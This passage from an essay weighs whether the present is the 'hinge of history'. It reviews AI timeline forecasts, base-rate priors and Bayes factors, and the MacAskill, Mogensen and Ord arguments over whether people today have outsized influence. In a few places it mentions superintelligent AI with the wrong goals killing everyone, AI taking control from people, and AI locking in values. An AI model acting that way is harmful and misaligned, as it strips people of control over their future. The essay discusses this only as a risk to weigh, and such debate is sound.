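Faster AI progress doesn't by itself make explosive growth likely, because growth also depends on bottlenecks in the rest of the economy. Nor is it evidence about leverage. For example, Garfinkel's Englishman of 1780 could have recorded the power of every steam engine in the country without learning how to make the industrial revolution go better.

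### Forecasts and what they forecast

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. One of the group's milestones is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the equivalent for research, where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI.

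In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of three forecasters, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Eli Lifland's median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

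That is a large change to base mainly on one heavily redacted report, though the forecasters had reasons for it. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR found, and people should change their minds a lot when something they thought so unlikely happens. But the new dates depend on METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up being roughly right, and on the acceleration continuing. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks people who moved their dates because of METR should have done so months earlier.

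The group's methods also leave much room for disagreement. In August it acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. As a made-up example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they would work 2 times as fast after six months, 3 times after a year and 5 times after 18 months. Small errors in the estimates of today's speed-up or its doubling time can move the forecast by years.

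Other forecasters use different milestones. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. At the other end is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, which may influence his forecast. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2045 also comes from the definitions, since a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive years before AI can do every remote job. Most of the gap probably doesn't, because people who expect an intelligence explosion think that AI able to do all AI research would soon learn to do the other jobs.

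### How earlier forecasts turned out

Karnofsky's dates are still in the future, so the track record consists mostly of shorter-term forecasts of test results. These have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, which came out that month, reached only a little over two. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts how a METR researcher made predictions for 2026 on 14 January and found a month later that the ones about software already looked "much too conservative". Greenblatt has also underestimated progress. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

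Whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the scenario in *AI 2027* can depend on the measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR is right, AI's contribution to research speed is about five months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold. Both could be right if AI helps researchers a great deal but is unreliable when working alone.

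Even sceptics now forecast earlier dates for the larger change. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, also called *AI Timelines*, three forecasters gave their medians for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40, which put Erdil's date around 2063. His later figure of 2045 is for a slightly different event, but it's almost two decades sooner. Agreement on the direction is some evidence that the change is closer, though these people read the same data and one another's work, and none of the forecast dates has arrived. The history of AI gives some reason to doubt confident dates, since researchers made some very optimistic predictions between 1956 and 1973. However, Karnofsky's source on that period found that people now commonly exaggerate how extreme the hype was.

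### Why 2027 and 2045 lead to different plans

People who expect the change in 2027 and people who expect it in 2045 both think it will probably come this century, but later forecasts support that claim less firmly. A median of 2045 leaves half the probability for later years, including some for after 2100 or never. Karnofsky's 2021 forecast had a median of 2060 and left a third of the probability beyond the end of the century.

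Which forecast is right matters a great deal to someone deciding what to do next year. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 would finish too late to help if AI takes over AI research in 2027, but would have about fifteen years of work ahead if Erdil is right. Under the shortest forecasts, there might also be too little time to negotiate a new law or treaty.

A commenter on the EA Forum's version of *Broad timelines* thinks it makes sense to concentrate on the earlier dates. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They argue that effort achieves more if automation comes early, because fewer people are working on the problem, the risk is higher, and the world will have changed less, so plans made now are more likely to suit it. This could be a good reason to prepare for an early date even if a later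 one is more likely, but it doesn't make the early date more probable.

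## How unlikely the claim is before any evidence

Even if AI transforms the world within twenty years, it would be surprising if, out of everyone who will ever live, the people alive now had the most influence over the future. In his base-rates argument, MacAskill estimates how likely this claim, the hinge of history hypothesis, is before we look at any specific evidence for it (its prior probability). He then asks whether the evidence could be strong enough to overcome such a low prior.

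### Counting the people still to come

The argument begins with what Nick Bostrom calls the Self-Sampling Assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of all observers of your kind. If m out of n people have some property and you know nothing else about yourself, you should put the chance that you have it at m/n. For example, someone in Scotland should start with a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people there. MacAskill thinks we should make our starting estimate of our own influence in the same way.

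He then estimates how many people there will be. Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years, or ten million centuries. Even with only a billion people in each century, that makes 10¹⁶. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, with as many people around each as on Earth, there would be 10²⁴. The prior probability that we are among the million most influential is then 10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸, or one in a million trillion, which is about the chance of drawing a royal flush three times in a row. MacAskill doesn't need the exact number, because even with just a hundred trillion people to come, the prior would be one in 100 million, closer to the chance of winning a lottery.

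Some of this improbability comes from picking out a million people rather than a period of time. About eight billion people are alive today, so even if they included all of the million most influential people, a random person would have only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being one. We could ask instead whether the single most influential person will be one of, say, ten billion people who live this century. The prior for that is 10¹⁰ ÷ 10²⁴, or one in 100 trillion, which is ten thousand times higher but still extremely low.

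MacAskill measures the evidence needed to overcome such a prior with the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. (In a footnote he defines it as the odds *after* seeing the evidence, but his calculation uses the standard meaning.) Raising the probability from one in 100 million (odds of 1 to about 100 million) to one in ten (odds of 1 to 9) takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which he rounds to ten million.

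A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". Even decisive evidence would only raise the probability from one in 100 million to one in a million. MacAskill sees no reason to give informal arguments about AI or extinction much more weight than a well-run trial, and certainly not three million times more.

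### A deck dealt in perfect order

Ordinary evidence can overcome a very low prior. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it out, the chance of getting that exact sequence is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you're right to believe you saw it. Lottery winners, too, can be confident they've won after just checking their tickets.

MacAskill answers that the hinge of history hypothesis is *fishy* as well as improbable. Suppose a pack of cards comes out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit in turn. If someone shuffled the pack, this sequence is exactly as unlikely as any other, but it could also mean that nobody shuffled it. If new packs always come in this order, and there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that nobody had shuffled this one, then an unshuffled pack is about 10⁶⁵ times more likely than a lucky shuffle.

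People who conclude that they live at the most influential time ever may have reasoned badly, and MacAskill gives several reasons to suspect this. Current events are more vivid to us than future ones or past ones we take for granted. People who want more action to prevent extinction, himself included, have a motive to judge the risk to be high. People have also been badly wrong about the importance of events before. He quotes Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin, who urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king did unify China, so Li Si was right that the moment mattered. But the dynasty lasted only about 15 years, and few people today would call its founding the most important event in history.

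How much this weakens the evidence depends on how often people would have equally good evidence and be wrong. In an early version of the argument, MacAskill assumed this would happen in about one century in a hundred, which limits the Bayes factor to about 100. This estimate seems hasty because it treats every reason for thinking one's own time is special as the same kind of evidence. Li Si had nothing comparable to repeated measurements of machines doing research, though the measurements are mostly evidence about timing rather than leverage.

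### Averaging over possible futures

The calculation assumes that an enormous number of people are still to come, but nobody knows whether that is true. Mogensen thinks the hypothesis should refer only to the *expected* number of future people, and he shows that this changes the prior greatly.

Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live later. It's tempting to divide 1 by the expected value of N, written E(N), which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. But the Self-Sampling Assumption gives a different answer. If N is some definite number n, your chance of being among the million most influential is 1/n. Since we don't know n, we have to average those chances:

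prior = sum over all n of (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

These two numbers can be very different. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a world will contain ten people or a million. Your chance of being the most influential person there is about 1 in 20, because there's a 50% chance that the world has only ten people, in which case your chance is 1 in 10, and the larger world adds almost nothing. Dividing 1 by the expected number of people, 500,005, would instead give you a chance of about 1 in 500,000.

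In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation, of 7.7 billion people, is the last. In that case N is 7,700, so this possibility contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the prior. That is about 13 trillion times higher than MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion, which is why Mogensen puts the difference at thirteen orders of magnitude or more. Adding trillions of people to the other possible futures wouldn't lower the prior below 1 in 77,000.

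He says MacAskill's 2019 draft appears to use the mistaken method. MacAskill gave civilization a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, or ten billion centuries, which makes an expected million centuries, and then took one in a million as the prior for this century being the most influential.

Counting people who have already lived might restore a low prior. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the chance of being among the million most influential people ever is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that someone deciding whether to spend money or save it only needs to compare us with future people. MacAskill himself also believes that we have more influence than anyone in the past.

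### Decisive because we may be last

The prior of 1 in 77,000 is low mostly because we are picking a million people out of 7.7 billion. If we compare generations instead, a 10% chance that ours is the last gives at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential from now on, since there would be no later generations to compare it with.

The reply is also limited, because almost all of the probability comes from futures in which humanity ends with us, where we would be the most influential generation by default. Our influence could still matter enormously, because if we could have prevented humanity's extinction, its survival depended on us. Since we don't know in advance whether humanity will survive, we have good reason to try to prevent its extinction. So Mogensen preserves the idea that Parfit mostly had in mind, that the present may be decisive because humanity may end.

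His argument doesn't make it more plausible that humanity will survive, fill the galaxy, and turn out to have had its most influential members in our time. If a trillion trillion people follow us, the prior that the most influential people live now is still one in a million trillion, however likely extinction is.

People who worry about extinction for the sake of the far future usually need something like this second claim too. If the risk were 10% in every generation, humanity would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting another hundred generations (0.9¹⁰⁰), so there would be little future to save. Anyone who thinks the danger is that high now, and that a vast future is likely if we survive it, must believe in a time of perils, which makes our time very different from nearly all later ones.

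### Ord's prior

Toby Ord thinks it's wrong to start by giving everyone an equal chance of living in the most important century, because humanity can die out or have its values permanently fixed only once. If the risk of such an event is a constant 1% a century, the chance that it comes in the first century is 1%, but the chance that it comes in the hundredth is only about 0.37%, because it must not have happened in any of the previous 99.

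We don't know the risk per century, so Ord uses a rule for events that have never happened before. Under the mathematician Laplace's version, something that hasn't happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Ord prefers a variant called the Jeffreys prior, which gives 1/(2n + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 under the Jeffreys prior. But he thinks it makes more sense to count lives than years, and about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. That raises the chances to about 5% and 2.5%.

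MacAskill calls this proposal a red herring. The answer changes a lot depending on whether we start counting from, say, the first humans or the industrial revolution. Ord's method would also have led us to expect the most influential people to have lived already, since Laplace's rule gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event. And it treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". If we applied the same rule to strength, the first person who ever lived should have thought she had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow her.

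The chances don't even add up to 1, although someone has to be the most influential. If there will be exactly three people, Laplace's rule gives the first a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, for a total of 3/4.

Ord replied that he means the rule for cases where the number of people is very uncertain, or where an early event rules out later ones, and not for just any superlative when that number is known. This is a good answer, but it means that Ord is estimating the chance of a decisive event, while MacAskill is estimating the chance that people can do something about it. For example, an AI system could lock in the world's values in 2040 even if nobody in 2039 had a realistic way to change the outcome.

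Still, we don't have to be certain which prior is right. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a set of notes on MacAskill's chapter, is sympathetic to spreading our confidence over several. If we gave Ord's 2.5% a weight of 1% after counting its poor record against it, our overall prior would be at least 1 in 4,000. A Bayes factor of about 440 would raise that to one in ten. That is a lot to expect from informal arguments, but it is far less than ten million.

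### The surprise of being early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks MacAskill should be surprised mostly by how early we live, rather than by how influential we might be. If a trillion trillion people will live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion. Roughly a tenth of those 100 billion are alive now, so belonging to the most influential generation is only about ten times as surprising as being this early. But we have very good evidence that we are early, if the future is long. And it isn't strange for early times to matter more, since a small population on one planet can die out more easily than one spread over many stars.

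If being so early still seems too great a coincidence, he thinks we should mostly doubt that we are early. The future may be short, or we may be badly confused about our situation. MacAskill answers that we could fail to be influential for many other reasons. We might know too little, have the wrong values, or have few chances to affect the long run. He finds it odd to put nearly all the weight on one explanation.

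But MacAskill agrees that being so early should move us a very long way from the prior. In a discussion of the early version of his argument, he put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called that range "very made-up". Greg Lewis, another participant in the discussion, objected that this fits badly with the rest of the argument. Getting from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 takes a Bayes factor of 100,000. The two figures are for slightly different claims, since the first is about a million people and the second about a century, but MacAskill seems willing to let informal considerations about our place in history count for a thousand times more than "decisive" evidence. If so, it's hard to see why arguments about AI or engineered diseases couldn't count for a lot too.

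In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky gives a similar reply to the burden-of-proof worry. He accepts that any given century is unlikely to be the most important, but he thinks many things make this one special even before considering AI, such as its extraordinary rate of economic growth. If faster-growing centuries tend to be more influential, and this is one of the 80 or so fastest-growing, the prior probability that it is the most important is closer to 1 in 80.

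Shlegeris also argues that anyone who rejects direct work because it would make us too special should be suspicious of very long-term investment for the same reason. If money can grow for thousands of years, people who live early enough to start investing have far better opportunities than almost anyone later. MacAskill isn't contradicting himself, because his definition of influentialness leaves out investment.

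MacAskill says that if you can't believe we are among the most influential people ever, you have to reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence. *Some initial thoughts* suggests keeping the account and concluding instead that something is wrong with a prior that makes it nearly impossible. If a climate scientist in the 1980s calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could kill everyone, it would be strange to tell her that she is almost certainly wrong because the galaxy has so many stars.

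Shlegeris made a related point about the 2019 draft. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years requires a risk of only about one in a billion per century. MacAskill had by then reworded the argument to assume a long future, and Shlegeris accepted that this objection no longer applied. MacAskill can also accept that the scientist may be right about the danger, because high risk gives people little influence if it's very hard to reduce. But this reply depends on the factual claim that we can do little about the risk, which would need to be checked.

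### Living in a simulation

Bad reasoning could explain why our time seems so important, but so could our living in a computer simulation. In his 2003 simulation argument, Bostrom imagined very advanced civilizations running detailed simulations of people like their ancestors. If they ran many of these, simulated people would far outnumber the originals and might have no way to tell that they were simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach that stage, almost none of those that do run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one.

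If our descendants run simulations of the past, they might simulate the most important periods most often, just as historians today write far more about the industrial revolution than about fourth-century Indonesia. Suppose they ran a thousand simulations of the most important century and ten of a less important one. Only 1 in 1,001 people who seemed to live in the most important century would really live there, compared with 1 in 11 for the other century. Seeming to live in the most important century would therefore be evidence that we are in a simulation.

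It would also be evidence that we have much less influence than we think. People in a simulation can't settle the real galaxy, and whoever runs the simulation may switch it off. MacAskill used this as a separate argument against the hypothesis in the early version but left it out of his chapter. He was reluctant to give it much weight because a more ordinary explanation is that the arguments for living at the hinge aren't very good.

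That reluctance seems sensible, since nobody knows whether simulated people would have experiences or whether anyone would want to create them. The argument is also a weaker reason to stop caring about the far future than it may seem. If our descendants simulate the hinge of history, some people must have lived through the real one. If there is even a 1 in 1,001 chance that we are those people and our choices could affect a trillion trillion others, the expected stakes are still enormous.

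### The doomsday argument

MacAskill's argument is easy to confuse with the doomsday argument, which uses the Self-Sampling Assumption to conclude that humanity will probably end fairly soon. You are roughly the 100 billionth person to be born. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. The chance that a random person has your place in the birth order is 1 in 200 billion under the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion under the larger. Your place is therefore evidence for the smaller total, with a Bayes factor of 1,000. If you gave the smaller total a 1% chance beforehand, you should now give it about 91%.

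MacAskill supposes that the future is long and concludes that we are probably not the most influential people, whereas the doomsday argument concludes that the future is short. He also accepts the *self-indication assumption*, which cancels the doomsday argument. Under this assumption, the fact that you exist makes worlds with more people proportionally more likely. The larger total contains 1,000 times as many people, so it becomes 1,000 times as likely, which exactly offsets the evidence from your place in the order. But a random person in the larger world remains very unlikely to be its most influential, so the base-rates argument still holds.

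The self-indication assumption initially affects Mogensen's reply. In the coin-toss world, it makes the million-person outcome 100,000 times as likely as the ten-person one. Your chance of being the most influential person then falls to 1 in 500,005, which is 1 divided by the expected number of people. But suppose you learn that you are one of the first ten people, and that early people are as likely as others to be influential. The two outcomes become equally likely again, and your chance goes back up to about 1 in 20. We are in the same position because we know roughly how many people lived before us, so Mogensen's method is right for us even if we accept both assumptions.

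### The next thousand years

A donor may not care whether people a million years from now will have more influence, because there may be no way to pass money on to them. MacAskill accepts this and considers the weaker claim that we are among the most influential people who will live in the next 1,000 years or so. He thinks this is much more plausible, though still unlikely before any evidence. He also warns against being certain that money can't last longer than that, because a fund that did survive might come to own a large share of the world.

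*Some initial thoughts* estimates the probability of the weaker claim. If exactly one 20-year period in the next 1,000 years will be the time when it's best to spend money rather than save it, then with no other information, the chance that we are in it is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 50. That might justify spending a little now even without further evidence. It is also low enough to make us sceptical when someone says the period has arrived, but ordinary evidence could change our minds. A Bayes factor of between five and six would raise the chance to 1 in 10, and a factor of 49 would raise it to 1 in 2.

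## Whether people today can do more than people in the past or future

MacAskill's second argument against the hinge of history hypothesis is that people have become more influential over time, mainly because they know more and have better opportunities. He bases this on comparisons with the past. For example, he thinks someone in 1600 who wanted to help the far future should have left their money to us instead of spending it. We should expect knowledge and opportunities to keep growing, so the people who live after us will probably be more influential than we are. Unlike his base-rates argument, this one doesn't depend on how many people will ever live.

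### From 1600 to now

MacAskill asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600. An asteroid or a supervolcano could have caused a global disaster, but nobody knew about these dangers or could have done anything about them. Educated people believed that witches could summon storms, that piles of straw produced mice, and that a murdered body would bleed in the presence of the murderer. They could not have known how long humanity might last.

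He thinks their moral views were an even bigger problem. Most of them believed that women and people of other races and religions mattered less than Christian European men, that slavery was natural, and that heretics deserved cruel punishment, so a generous donor could easily have paid for something we now think is terrible.

The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer, because by then people could know that new technology might be dangerous. But they could do little about AI or engineered diseases. Scientists didn't work out until the 1980s that smoke from a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter", and they reached a consensus on climate change between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, the study of how to value creating new people, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill doubts that anyone would have reliably put existential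 risk first without it.

He finds the same pattern in opportunities to help people alive at the time. In the 1920s, nobody could buy cheap lifesaving medicines for the world's poorest people. By the 1970s, donors could. Eradicating smallpox turned out to be extremely cost-effective, but donors had little way to know in advance that it would do so much better than the many aid projects that failed.

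An example from the chapter shows why knowledge matters so much. Suppose the right use of some money is worth 1 unit of good and any other use is worth nothing. You have a 60% chance of choosing correctly, and someone in the future has an 80% chance. Passing the money on to them raises the expected good from 0.6 to 0.8, so it would be worth doing even if almost a quarter of the money were lost.

We still have much to learn, including how well civilization would recover from a huge disaster, how to forecast more than a few years ahead, and how to weigh a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount of good. MacAskill argues that people still shouldn't wait forever to learn more before spending, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to improve.

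We clearly know more than people did in 1600, but growing knowledge gives later generations more influence only if the opportunities to use it last. People in 2100 will probably understand nuclear war far better than the Soviet officers who argued over firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962, but that understanding would have come too late to prevent a war those officers started. We would also see the same rise in influence since 1600 whether influence was about to peak or would keep rising for another thousand years.

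### The most influential people so far

The argument implies that we are the most influential people who have lived so far. Mogensen objects that MacAskill's own prior should make him doubt this, since a random person is unlikely to belong to the most influential group. He also notes that MacAskill says little about whether earlier people were more influential than those who came before them. The comparisons show that people today are more influential than people in 1970, 1920 and 1600, but not that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1300. A single recent jump in influence would explain these comparisons about as well as a steady rise, but would give us much less reason to expect influence to keep rising.

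The point about the missing comparisons seems stronger than the one about the prior. About eight billion of the 100 billion or more people who have ever lived are alive now, so the prior probability that the most influential person so far is one of them is up to 8%. Evidence with a Bayes factor of about 12 would raise that to even odds, and the change in what people know and can do since 1600 could plausibly be evidence that strong.

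People at some times in the past may also have had great influence over the future. MacAskill allows that people in 1600 might have shaped lasting values through religious institutions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he suggests that the American Founding Fathers may have shaped the very long-run future, if the United States develops superintelligence first and liberal values become part of the institutions that follow. The Founders knew almost nothing of modern science, but they were deliberately trying to make certain values last. If those values do shape the very long-run future, the Founders may have had more influence than anyone did in 1920.

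Mogensen is also puzzled by how later people could have more influence than earlier ones, when earlier people affect everything later people do. The explanation must be that MacAskill's measure leaves out good done through investment. If someone in 1600 did good only by giving later people more money or better values, that good may not count towards their influentialness. The comparison therefore depends on how we define influentialness.

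### Whose beliefs, and what counts as spending

MacAskill says that when we calculate the expected good someone could do, we should use our own probabilities. This is a problem for his account of 1600. Suppose a donor then could have funded any one of ten projects, and we know that one was worth 100 units of good and the others nothing. By our probabilities, the donor could have done 100 units of good. But a donor who had no idea which project was best and picked one at random would have done only 10 in expectation. The inductive argument depends on the lower number, but the definition seems to give the higher one.

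Moral mistakes cause the same problem, because they make people less likely to choose the best option without making that option any worse. Mogensen suggests asking instead how much good people would have done if they had *tried* to do the most good by spending directly. We use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen and our own to judge how good the choice was. This measure gives 10 in the example and seems to be what MacAskill has in mind.

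It's hard to separate direct spending from investment. MacAskill counts both saving money and spending time to increase the number of impartial altruists as investment. Yet he suggests that people in 1600 might have had direct influence by shaping society's values through religion. It isn't clear why persuading people to care about strangers should count as investment if persuading them to oppose torture does not.

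Defining an investment as anything done for a distant payoff is too broad, because longtermists do almost everything for a distant payoff. Preventing a nuclear war mainly for the sake of people who will live in a million years would be as much an investment as buying shares. The only possible answer to "Should longtermists spend or invest?" would then be "invest", but MacAskill clearly means it as an open question.

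Perhaps it is best to draw the line by who makes the final decision. If you put money in a fund, later people decide how to use it, whereas if you buy a telescope to look for asteroids, you have decided for them. This covers the choice most donors face, though recruiting altruists would still fall partly on each side.

Mogensen's last objection is that donors need to compare spending with investing at the same time. If both have become more valuable at the same rate, the rise in the value of spending doesn't show that we should save. This is right in principle, but it matters only if savings are very insecure. Suppose spending a sum in 1970 would have done 10 units of good, and spending it now would do 100. Even with no interest, a donor in 1970 would have done better to save unless there was at least a 90% chance of losing the money. Governments do seize funds and trustees do change their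 aims, but if savings are reasonably safe, a rising trend is a reason to save.

Some philosophers think we should stop trying to settle on a definition. Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, assessed six definitions from philosophers, futurists and activists, and added one of their own based on decision theory. They wanted a definition that centres on human agency, helps people make decisions and has implications for how to use resources, but found that none fully met all three criteria. They recommend focusing on specific risks and decisions, and they think current dangers justify strong action whether or not this is the most critical time in history. That is good advice for someone working on pandemics, but someone deciding whether to give money away now or save it still has to compare the present with the future, at least roughly.

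### Life on a single planet

MacAskill grants that our time is unusual in some ways that could give us more influence. If humanity spreads through the galaxy, almost everyone who ever lives will live in a civilization with many planets. While we all live on one planet, a single disaster could kill everyone. A given sum of money is also a much larger share of humanity's resources than it would be with a million planets as rich as Earth. And we can talk to almost anyone instantly, while a message takes four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 to cross the galaxy.

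MacAskill thinks this should make us much more confident in the hypothesis, especially because civilization is so small compared with what it could become. He finds Parfit's point that spreading out would make us safer less persuasive. The chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth is about one in a million per century. Astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids wider than 10 kilometres, and many mammals survived the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

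The bigger dangers wouldn't stay on one planet. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and attributes almost two-thirds of that to superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. An AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach people on Mars too. A second planet also wouldn't help much if all of humanity settled on a mistaken moral view or fell under a permanent tyranny.

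MacAskill also thinks that if technological progress slows, it could be thousands or tens of thousands of years before many people live beyond Earth. Even then they may stay within the solar system, where communication is fairly quick, since light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour. If this period lasts 10,000 years, living on one planet gives us no reason to think that our century is the most influential of the 100 it contains.

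### A short period of fast growth

MacAskill considers fast growth the strongest argument for the hypothesis. The economy can't keep growing at its present rate for 10,000 years, so we live in an unusual period. If the future depends on a particular invention, a century with ten times as many inventions is, other things equal, about ten times as likely to include it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in our period of fast growth, and that this period lasts 10,000 years. Spreading that chance evenly over the 100 centuries gives each one 0.1%. If we knew only that Earth would stay habitable for another ten million centuries, we would give each century a chance of one in ten million, so taking growth into account makes our estimate for this century 10,000 times as high. This century is still very unlikely to be the most influential, and we would need a Bayes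 factor of about 110 to get from 0.1% to 10%, and about 1,000 to get to 50%.

This century would be more special if the period of fast growth were shorter. Growth has been this fast for only about two centuries, and if it lasts for 500 years in total, an average century in that period gets 2% instead of 0.1%. Evidence that population decline or a shortage of new ideas will soon slow growth would therefore make this century seem more special, even though it would make a growth explosion less likely.

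Evidence about a particular technology could be more informative. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the arrival of transformative AI is the most influential time, and you accept Karnofsky's estimate of a two-thirds chance that it arrives by 2100. That alone gives this century almost a 7% chance of being the most influential. Better forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive could raise this to at most 10%. To go higher, we would need evidence that people can foresee how their choices will affect the outcome, that the effects will last, and that people who live later won't have an even better opportunity. Past cases in which people deliberately changed the direction of a technology, and the change lasted, would help.

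Fast growth can also reduce our influence. In a stable world, it's easier to plan a project that will benefit people in 200 years, and because most people care mainly about their own lifetimes, longtermists can find good projects that nobody else has funded. MacAskill points out that they lose this advantage when technology changes in ways they can't predict.

In his later interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave an example of how hard very fast change would be to manage. He imagined everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 happening in ten years, while people still thought and made decisions at their normal speed. The bombing of Hiroshima would come about three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who helped manage the real crisis, said that those involved would probably have taken much riskier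 actions if they had had only a day or so to decide.

People could still have a lot of influence just before a decisive change. To affect an important decision two years away, they don't need to predict the next two centuries of technology.

### How MacAskill changed his mind

In the chapter, MacAskill concluded that we have positive reasons to think "the most influential people are yet to be born". In 2025, he told 80,000 Hours that "the next five or 10 years really are a special time". Unlike the arguments about growth and planets, his reason applies to a particular decade. Spending on AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. In a hypothetical case where AI spending starts at 1% of the economy and its share doubles every year, it would reach 64% after six years and could not double again. If progress depends on spending, we should expect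 unusually fast progress before spending hits that limit.

He had also come to trust detailed reasoning about causes more than the assumption that our time isn't special. He says this approach "has consistently had the right answer" on how COVID would spread, when a vaccine would arrive, the growth of solar power, and progress in AI.

It's reasonable to learn from this, but it isn't very strong evidence. MacAskill says he kept track only informally and wishes he had done it properly, so he may remember the successes better than the failures. He also says that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, don't share many of his current views. Being right about solar power is also quite different from being right about which people will have the most influence over the next billion years.

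His experience with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is more relevant to leverage. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars for the book and found them frustrating, because he thought the work was too speculative to have much effect. He now says he was wrong, and that those ideas have had an enormous influence on how people discuss AI. So a few people thinking about a technology years in advance can change what others say about it, though we don't yet know whether their work has made the future better.

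In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates how much this century could settle about the value of the future. He expects the variance in that value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall "by about a third this century". Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The variance would fall by a third if events this century changed the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction. He thinks most of the reduction will come from things other than human extinction or AI taking control from people.

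He presents this estimate as his own view and doesn't calculate it. If he is right, at most two later centuries could be expected to settle as much as this one, because all the expected reductions can't add up to more than the variance we start with. That would make this one of the three most decisive centuries from now on, but not necessarily one of the most *influential*, because a lot could be settled by accident, or by a few powerful people whom nobody else can affect.

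In his newer work, MacAskill also replies to the inductive argument. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) agree that we can sometimes leave hard problems to people in the future, who may know far more than we do and may have superintelligent AI to help them. But they say that some problems will arise before such help is available and some opportunities will close early, so the people who know the most may come too late to act on them. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, which summarises a 2026 paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, adds that we could influence whether any values and institutions get locked in this century, and which ones.

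In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare possible dates for the arrival of human-level AI. They separate the probability of each date from its "leverage", meaning how much good we could expect to do if that date turned out to be right. For example, if there is a 20% chance of early AI and a 40% chance of late AI, preparing for early AI is better only if we could do more than twice as much good in that case. They doubt that an early date would obviously give us more leverage, so even someone who is sure that AI will make this century decisive can't assume that the next few years matter most.

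## Whether choices made this century would last

Changes made this century could transform the world and still matter little to the far future, because later people may undo them. If a change has a 1% chance of being reversed each century, it lasts 100 centuries on average. But Earth may stay habitable for ten million centuries, and a change would last that long on average only if its chance of reversal were about one in ten million per century. Extinction would easily meet that condition, since nobody would be left to reverse it. Lock-in, where the values or institutions of one time keep control indefinitely, might meet it too. *Preventing* extinction is harder to assess, because humanity could survive this century and still die out in the next.

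### How lock-in could work

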